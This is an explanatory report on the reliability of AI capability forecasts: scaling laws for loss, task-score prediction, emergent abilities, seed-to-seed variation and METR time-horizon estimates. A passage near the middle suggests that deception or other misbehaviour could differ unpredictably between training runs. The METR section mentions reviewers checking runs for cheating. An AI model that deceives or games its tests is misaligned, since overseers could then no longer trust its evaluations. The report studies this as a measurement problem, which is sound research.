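OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated the furthest in compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using partial results, it forecast the model's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate.

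The constant c matters a great deal in an extrapolation this long. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares fits to the GPT-4 curve with and without it. Including c raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and the share of variation in loss that the curve explains from 96% to 99.99%. A curve without c falls towards zero loss, which no model can reach, even though 96% would count as an excellent fit in most fields.

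In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from runs that took 300 times less compute, with a relative error of 0.7%. They fitted four constants to five runs, the largest with 411 million parameters. With only one more run than constants, the scatter around the curve could reveal almost nothing about the likely error, so the prediction's success depended on the larger model's loss following the same curve.

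The strongest evidence comes from forecasts published before the result is known, because a developer who already knows the result has more reason to announce a forecast that succeeded than one that failed. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published such a forecast for Delphi, a series of models built to a single recipe. It forecast the final loss of the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, to within 0.2% using 300 times less compute, according to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Near Chinchilla's scale, a 0.2% error in loss would be equivalent to a difference of about 15% in compute. In spring 2026 the team preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion parameters). Liang (2026) reports in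 *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the actual loss was lower, which is better for the developer but still a forecast error.

| Forecast | Gap in compute | Fixed before the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10,000 times or more | Yes, published afterwards | "High accuracy" |
| Gadre and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 300 times | No, a test on held-out runs | 0.7% error |
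| Marin, 25 billion parameters | 300 times | Yes, pre-registered | Within 0.2% |

### Tests with larger errors

Systematic tests have found larger errors. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to five published sets of language-model runs, each time holding back roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute. The typical error on the held-out runs was 2.3% for the original Chinchilla data, 2.2% for the largest set, and over 9% for two others, one of which includes models trained on the same text many times. On the data from Gadre and colleagues it was 3.7%, about five times the error of that group's own forecast. But Gadre and colleagues had tuned and selected the small runs they used and were predicting one particular model, whereas Bryant and Liu scored every held-out run.

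Accuracy also depends on how much more compute the larger model uses than the runs used for fitting. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) trained models with up to 2 billion parameters and found that the Chinchilla formula extrapolated well to about 20 times the compute used for fitting, but deteriorated quickly at 100 times and beyond. They saw the same pattern in the original Chinchilla data. Their alternative treats training as a noisy descent towards the bottom of a simple curved surface, and accounts for how many examples the model processes at each step. When the large runs used about 1,000 times the compute of the runs used for fitting, its error on the large runs was less than a third of the Chinchilla formula's, although it matched the small runs less closely.

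The choice of runs used to fit a scaling law can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a modified version on one large grid of runs. For the most distant predictions, the two formulas had similar errors when they were fitted to the full grid (2.46 and 2.32). When they were fitted to an L-shaped subset of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the modified version's (9.82 against 1.57).

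The formula failed at 100 times in one laboratory, while a similar method succeeded at 300 times in another. The difference may be partly due to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Li and Maddison started every model in their main experiment at the same learning rate. Marin used a rule that adjusts the rate as models train on more data, so its large runs were closer to scaled-up copies of its small ones.

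### What keeps the relation stable

A fitted scaling law applies to one family of architectures, one mixture of training data and one training recipe. Bryant and Liu list the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of examples per step among the choices that change the law. The fitted constants depend on all of these choices, so changing any one of them can make the old constants wrong.

Even precise loss measurements can give a misleading forecast if the measured models were trained differently from the planned runs. This happened with the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of how long they trained. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that a loss recorded partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ends at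 that point. Short training therefore looked less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times of each. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model sizes differ by a factor of about five.

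The regularity of scaling laws is partly a product of engineering. OpenAI built its training infrastructure for GPT-4 to behave predictably across scales. Gadre and colleagues searched 435 small configurations, discarded those that performed poorly for their compute, and left out a group that did unexpectedly well. This is reasonable for a developer who will tune the large run just as carefully. But the resulting curve describes well-tuned models, so a large run with a badly chosen setting can have a higher loss than the curve predicts.

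A shortage of fresh text can make a scaling law inaccurate even when the training recipe stays the same. The Chinchilla formula doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so ten passes through a billion tokens count the same as ten billion new ones. The formula also can't represent overfitting, in which a model that is large for its data memorises it and does worse on new text. Bryant and Liu add an overfitting term, separate the total number of examples from the number of unique ones, and cap the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing. Their version had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, typically by a factor of 1.5 over the best competing formula. A developer who fits the older formula to small runs on plentiful text could not tell from those runs that the large one will need to repeat text.

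### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different formula, because developers usually track the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the measured success rates stayed close to the extended curve. This forecast reached only twice the compute used for fitting, within a single run, while the pretraining forecasts reached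 300 times or more.

Longer extrapolations are harder because early data barely constrain the ceiling. While C is far below C_mid, the gain is approximately (R_max − R₀)(C/C_mid)^k. If a model starts at 30% and k is 1, a ceiling of 60% gives nearly the same early results as a ceiling of 90% with twice the C_mid. Khatri and colleagues also found that different training recipes reach different ceilings, so a developer can't assume that a new recipe has the same ceiling as an earlier one.

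## Why are particular skills and behaviours harder to predict than loss?

Loss averages a model's errors over millions of pieces of text on all kinds of subjects. A task score depends on perhaps a thousand questions on one subject, and each answer usually counts as either right or wrong. A developer who has forecast a planned model's loss still has to convert it into a task score, and this conversion adds further error.

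### The two-step forecast

A two-step forecast first predicts a loss from compute, or from model size and training data, and then predicts a task score from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight multiple-choice tests. The small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

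For the intermediate loss, they used the model's error on the correct answers to the test's own questions instead of its error on general text. They predicted this task loss with the same kind of formula that developers use for ordinary loss. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to convert it into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

L is the task loss, b is the score from guessing, b + a is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness.

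The effect of an error in the first step depends on where the model is on this curve. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, and with k = 10, an error of 0.04 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 7 percentage points if the model's loss is at the midpoint. The change is only about 0.2 points if the loss is 0.5 above the midpoint, where the model is still guessing. Forecasts are therefore most sensitive to such errors for skills that the planned model will have half learned. Small models that are all still guessing also provide little information about where the steep part of the curve begins.

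The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. HellaSwag has questions about how a short description continues, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions.

| Test | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
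| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

The two errors compound on ARC-Challenge and largely cancel on BoolQ, which was not one of the eight main tests because its results were noisy. The final forecast can therefore be accurate even when both steps are inaccurate. The full forecast missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger across the eight main tests.

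Some of this error comes from noisy data. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated between successive saved versions of one small model. Across ten tests, those with larger fluctuations also tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82. A close fit to small models was again a poor guide to the error at a larger scale. The average fitting error for the loss was at most 1.2% on any of the eight tests, but the prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by 5.2% on average.

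Knowing the future loss exactly would not remove the second error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), predictions from an S-shaped curve given the true loss on general text were still off by an average of 3.56 points across 66 tasks.

### Predicting the score directly

A forecaster can also fit the task score directly to compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) proposes the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where C is compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. Each time extra compute halves the right-hand side, Q rises to its square root, for example from 25% to 50% and then to 71%.

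They fitted the direct formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to compounding errors. Another table in the same paper covers twelve benchmarks and gives a higher average error for the direct formula, 4.7%, with individual errors ranging from 0.6% on science questions to 13% on a coding test.

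Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, they missed by more than 30 points on average. Their task was harder, because their two target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model and had far more training data per parameter than any of the small models. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed in this comparison and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. The direct method may therefore work well for short extrapolations and badly for long ones, though the two groups also used different formulas.

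Measurements tied to a task seem to predict performance on it better than general ones do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final accuracy from the first eighteenth of its training. Typical errors were 5.9 points with general loss, 5.5 with compute and 2.4 with a measure designed for the task. According to the paper, general loss and compute did worse because they carry no information about the particular task, so their relation to its score is more likely to drift as training continues.

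### How often scores follow a simple trend

These tests mostly used tasks on which small models already show some progress. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common such tasks are. They plotted score against loss for each of the 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had published results. They counted a task as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential.

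Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) passed. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores get worse as loss improves
- non-monotonic, where the trend changes direction
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay flat and then climb steeply.

The 39% is a rough figure. Although the paper is presented as a meta-analysis, this count comes from one project's models, none with more than 6.9 billion parameters. The paper also gives no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another analyst might sort some tasks differently. The remaining 61% are not all unpredictable. Performance on a breakthrough task follows an S-shaped curve, which a forecaster could fit with data from both sides of the steep part, but small models provide data from only one side.

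Lourie and colleagues checked whether trends hold when the setup changes by comparing results on ten tasks that a second project, DataDecide, had also used. On CommonsenseQA, the trend changed direction in the first project's results but was clean in the second's. Both projects had trained models on some of the same collections of web text. They differed in details such as model architecture, prompts and the number of answer choices per question, which most forecasters would not expect to change the shape of a trend.

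BoolQ had a trend in the first project's results but not in the second's, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of loss for the trend to show. A forecaster who had only the second set of results could not have told BoolQ apart from a task with no trend.

Even the text used to measure loss can change how training datasets compare. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

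### Why averages are easier to predict

Gadre and colleagues had used the same data to show that an average over tasks can be highly predictable. They used models that took 20 times less compute to predict the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on three collections of text. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a share of the true error rate.

| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | Average of 17 tasks |
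|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 79.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 25.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 82.0% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 2.94% |

An average score across tasks is easier to predict than a score on a single task because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a forecaster typically misses each of 17 tasks by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 10/√17, or about 2.4 points. Sudden improvements on different tasks also tend to come at different scales, so the average appears to improve gradually.

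The smallest errors in the table are probably due in part to luck. The same method was 3.6% off for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and much more training data. When Gadre and colleagues left the model that took the most compute to train out of the fit, the error for the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on each. This is a sensible way to avoid noise, but it excludes skills that appear only in larger models.

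A more recent forecast of an average also came close. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted 17 task scores, each from its own task loss, and combined them to forecast an index of 22 tasks. The forecast was 0.3837 and the measured value was 0.3865.

How predictable a task is depends on the forecasting method as well as the task. HellaSwag has the largest errors in Gadre and colleagues' table, but it was among the most predictable tests for Bhagia and colleagues, who missed its accuracy by only 1.4%. Gadre and colleagues report their misses as a share of the error rate, while Bhagia and colleagues use a share of accuracy, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to explain fully. Bhagia and colleagues also used the loss on HellaSwag's own answers and trained their small models on more data.

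### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models have it but small models don't, so that extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted it. In a well-known example, the accuracy of GPT-3 models at adding four-digit numbers stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose sharply in the largest.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates most such jumps. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, all of them must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then *p*^*L*. For an answer of 10 tokens:

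| Accuracy per token | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the whole answer | 0.1% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy per token can rise steadily while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A test with few questions makes the climb look even steeper. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time and each answer needs ten correct tokens, it would get no answers right on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it would appear to lack the ability entirely.

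Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved gradually with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model performed above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but the formula reproduced the shape of the published curves.

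This is good evidence that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the model. The score can still be hard to forecast, because a small proportional error in *p* becomes roughly *L* times as large in *p*^*L*. If a forecaster expects 93% accuracy per token and the model reaches 95%, the forecast for whole ten-token answers is 48% and the result is 60%. All-or-nothing scores are also often the relevant ones, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

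Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures as well as accuracy. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three measures began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a threshold. If this is right, models whose loss is still above the threshold provide almost no information about how fast the skill will improve below it.

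### Why smoother scoring is not enough

A year after the "mirage" paper, an overlapping group of researchers found a reason why many scores remain hard to predict even without a sudden jump. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

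To score a multiple-choice question, an evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among all possible texts, divides it by the total probability of the listed answers, and marks the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share. Researchers checked how closely the result for each question tracked compute at each stage. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage, but only 40% did once the calculation included the wrong answers, and fewer still after the final marking.

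Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer has 0.2 and the model picks the correct one. If all 0.6 is on one wrong answer, the model picks that instead. Even a precise forecast of the probability of the correct answer can't distinguish these cases. One study found that, for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

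These fluctuations also do not average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so upward and downward shifts need not cancel. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and using it did not restore the lost correlation. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough. Their explanation applies to multiple-choice tests, not to written answers or programs.

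### Differences between training seeds

Most of these studies of how a skill changes with scale plot one training run at each size, which assumes that a second run of the same recipe would give about the same result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training many models that differed only in their training seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As model size increased, more of the models did well. The most common accuracy jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and the average accuracy changed gradually over the same range.

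The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer, so strict scoring did not create them. There was also one real threshold, a minimum size below which models never succeeded and at which the high group abruptly appeared. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

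Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so researchers instead took Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models, and replaced the final layers with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions, using 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Almost all of these models scored near 0% when the share was 5%, and none did when it was above 20%. No model with 1.5 billion parameters fell into the group near 0% when the share was 10%.

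The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, not in how much knowledge it contained. Retraining the last layers is also a much smaller change than retraining a whole model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often full-scale runs would split this way.

Loss can be predictable when a skill is not. Across the same 80 seeds, training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU answers formed several. A forecast of training loss could have been almost exactly right for every run without showing which runs would fail the test.

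### What small models cannot reveal about a single run

Suppose that 70% of runs of a recipe would score 90% and the rest would score 10%. The average score is 66%, but no run scores near it. The standard deviation is 80 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 37 points.

A forecaster could train a thousand small models, measure how the share that succeed grows with size, and extrapolate to 70% for the planned model. The planned run would still have a 30% chance of failing. Training more small models reduces the uncertainty about the probability, but provides no information about the random choices in the planned run. Only evidence from that run, such as tests of partly trained versions, can reduce the remaining uncertainty. A developer could also train several models and keep the best, but this is rarely affordable at the largest scale.

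This randomness can also produce misleading trends. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four sizes, and the probability of success rises with size from 10% to 40%, 60% and 90%. The results will show a single jump from failure to success 68% of the time. In 28% of cases, at least one larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Both patterns look like a change in how success depends on size, even though the underlying probability rose at every step.

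### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. A forecaster who assumes that more compute always helps will get the direction of change wrong on these tasks. Extrapolating the decline can also fail. Zhao and colleagues recount that the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected tasks with this pattern, and that later work with larger models found that performance on most of the winning tasks was U-shaped, falling at first and then recovering.

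Zhao and colleagues also produced a U-shaped curve, using small models trained to count. As they made the models wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose, but accuracy among successful runs improved with each increase in width. The average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. In this case, a forecaster would need to predict separately how likely a run is to succeed and how accurate a successful run will be. It is not known whether the same explanation applies to the contest's tasks, which involved much larger models.

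### From skills to tendencies

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested which of two rules small models follow after being trained to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". A model could solve all the training examples by moving the sentence's main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, or by moving whichever auxiliary came first. The two rules give different results only on sentences where the first auxiliary isn't the main one, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

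Models that had learned either rule scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the other scores 0%. When six-layer models were trained on one data mixture with different random seeds, most scored 100% on these sentences and some scored 0%. Three-layer models trained on the same mixture clustered around 70%, so their scores could not have been used to predict that the six-layer models would split into two groups.

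The training data also strongly affected which rule the models learned. Among the sentences that the model only had to copy, the researchers varied the share whose structure favours the correct rule. Average accuracy on the separating sentences rose from near zero to about 80% when this share reached 10%. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, models trained from some seeds learned the wrong one.

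These models are tiny and the behaviour is harmless, so the result provides little evidence about how much rates of deception or other misbehaviour vary between runs of a large model. But a safety-relevant tendency could depend on a similar choice between rules that fit the training data equally well. Test results from one run would then be weak evidence about the next run of the same recipe, and ordinary test questions would not reveal the difference between the two runs.

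## How precisely is the growth in AI time horizons known?

Scores on a single task are a poor basis for a long-term forecast because they may stay flat, jump suddenly or differ between training seeds. The time horizon instead combines results from more than 200 tasks into a single length of human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method after finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. METR thought this made sense because models seemed to fail more often at stringing many steps together than at the individual steps.

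Forecasters use these measurements to estimate the newest model's time horizon and how quickly horizons double. The data determine the doubling time much more precisely than they determine any one model's horizon.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The calculation has six steps.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours.
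2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so timings of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks there are no usable timings, and an expert's estimate takes their place.
3. Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
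4. A fitting program finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable, using the formula p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families count for less.
5. METR reads the horizons from the curve. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).
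6. A bootstrap gives the interval. It resamples whole families first, because their tasks are similar, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, makes a useful example because METR has examined its estimate in detail. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve then gives these chances of success:

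| Task length for a person | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 37% |

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so its 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, and it should still succeed more than a third of the time at 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks.

### The interval around 12 hours

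METR published its first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon on 20 February 2026 and corrected it on 3 March. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 95% interval, which Cotra reports, is 5.3 to 66 hours.

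The interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task.

Both features follow from the shallow curve and the shortage of long tasks. Suppose the 12-hour tasks in the suite are slightly easier than most 12-hour tasks, so that the model solves 60% of them when it would solve 50% of all such tasks. With a β of 0.6, a curve through 60% at 12 hours falls to 50% at about 24 hours, so an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate doubles the estimated horizon. Errors of that size are to be expected, because a success rate near 50% measured on 20 independent tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

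When a model's horizon is 30 minutes, the suite has many tasks on both sides of it, and the model's failures on longer tasks constrain where the fitted curve crosses 50%. As horizons approach the length of the longest tasks, few failures remain to constrain it. In some bootstrap samples, the model solved most of the long tasks, so the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The intervals therefore widen as a suite saturates, even though METR measures each new model just as carefully.

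Narrowing the interval requires more long tasks, because running the model more times on the same tasks would help little. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 systems. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent given the task's length. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

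### Choices that move the estimate

In a March 2026 research note, METR tested how much its time horizon estimates depend on its method of analysis. Failures on very easy tasks had a surprisingly large effect. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit the data poorly. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

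METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and simple moving averages that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To test the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The most accurate method used the same β for every model, apparently because estimating a separate β for each model adds more noise than it removes.

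The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but cuts that of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from five machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6 being particularly good at optimisation, which these tasks require. If so, the high scores reflect real ability, but a handful of tasks can still move the estimate by several hours.

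METR's intervals leave out the error in human timings, because the method treats each task's length as exactly known. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. By the same calculation, averaging four timings reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.6. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are more likely to be METR's guesses than timings.

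These errors do not cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. METR therefore thinks most of the longest times are overestimates, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. As a simple check, METR reduced every length above 8 hours to 8 hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also added noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the case of no noise, which gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. This second method is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the lengths already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

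| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

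METR concludes that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the published interval, and that task selection remains the largest source of uncertainty. But every alternative in the table lowers the 50% horizon, and the last one lowers it almost to the bottom of the interval. The true horizon for the kind of work in this suite is therefore more likely below 12 hours than above.

### Does an extra hour always mean the same thing?

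Allowing for the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also improves predictions. They fitted two statistical models, each with one flexible curve shared by all the AI systems, to four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, holding out each fifth in turn. Both models beat METR's most accurate method on all twelve measures of prediction quality. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems, so this correction hardly affects the estimate for Opus 4.6.

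How difficulty changes with task length affects how to read past growth in time horizons. Where difficulty barely rises with length, a small gain in ability lets a model complete many more tasks of different lengths, so its horizon rises sharply. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes looks like about two doublings on METR's chart, but the chance of success rose only slightly at every task length.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's latent ability without converting it to hours. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, and ability accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of steady growth in latent ability than of growth in hours.

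The main difficulty for a forecaster is that the relation between task length and difficulty may change beyond 30 hours. It is close to a straight line from 30 minutes up to the longest existing tasks. If difficulty rises more slowly with length after that, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little change in ability. If it rises faster, horizons could stall while ability keeps improving. More precise measurements of the existing tasks can't settle which will happen, because the uncertainty is about whether the same relation holds for longer tasks.

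### Why the doubling time is better known

A forecaster estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + b × date.

The doubling time is 1/b. If every horizon is too high by a factor of 2.3, each base-2 logarithm is too high by 1.2, which changes the intercept a but not the slope b, so the doubling time stays the same. Errors from the choice of tasks also partly cancel, as they do whenever models are compared on the same benchmark.

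An error in one model's measured time horizon has a limited effect on the estimated growth rate when the series is long. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6 appeared about 35 months later with a horizon of 12 hours, which is 180 times as long, or 7.5 doublings of about 4.7 months each. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, there would have been 6.5 doublings of 5.4 months each, and if it were 24 hours, 8.5 doublings of 4.1 months. A twofold error in the last measurement therefore changes the doubling time by roughly 15%, and fitting a line that includes all the models in between would reduce the effect further.

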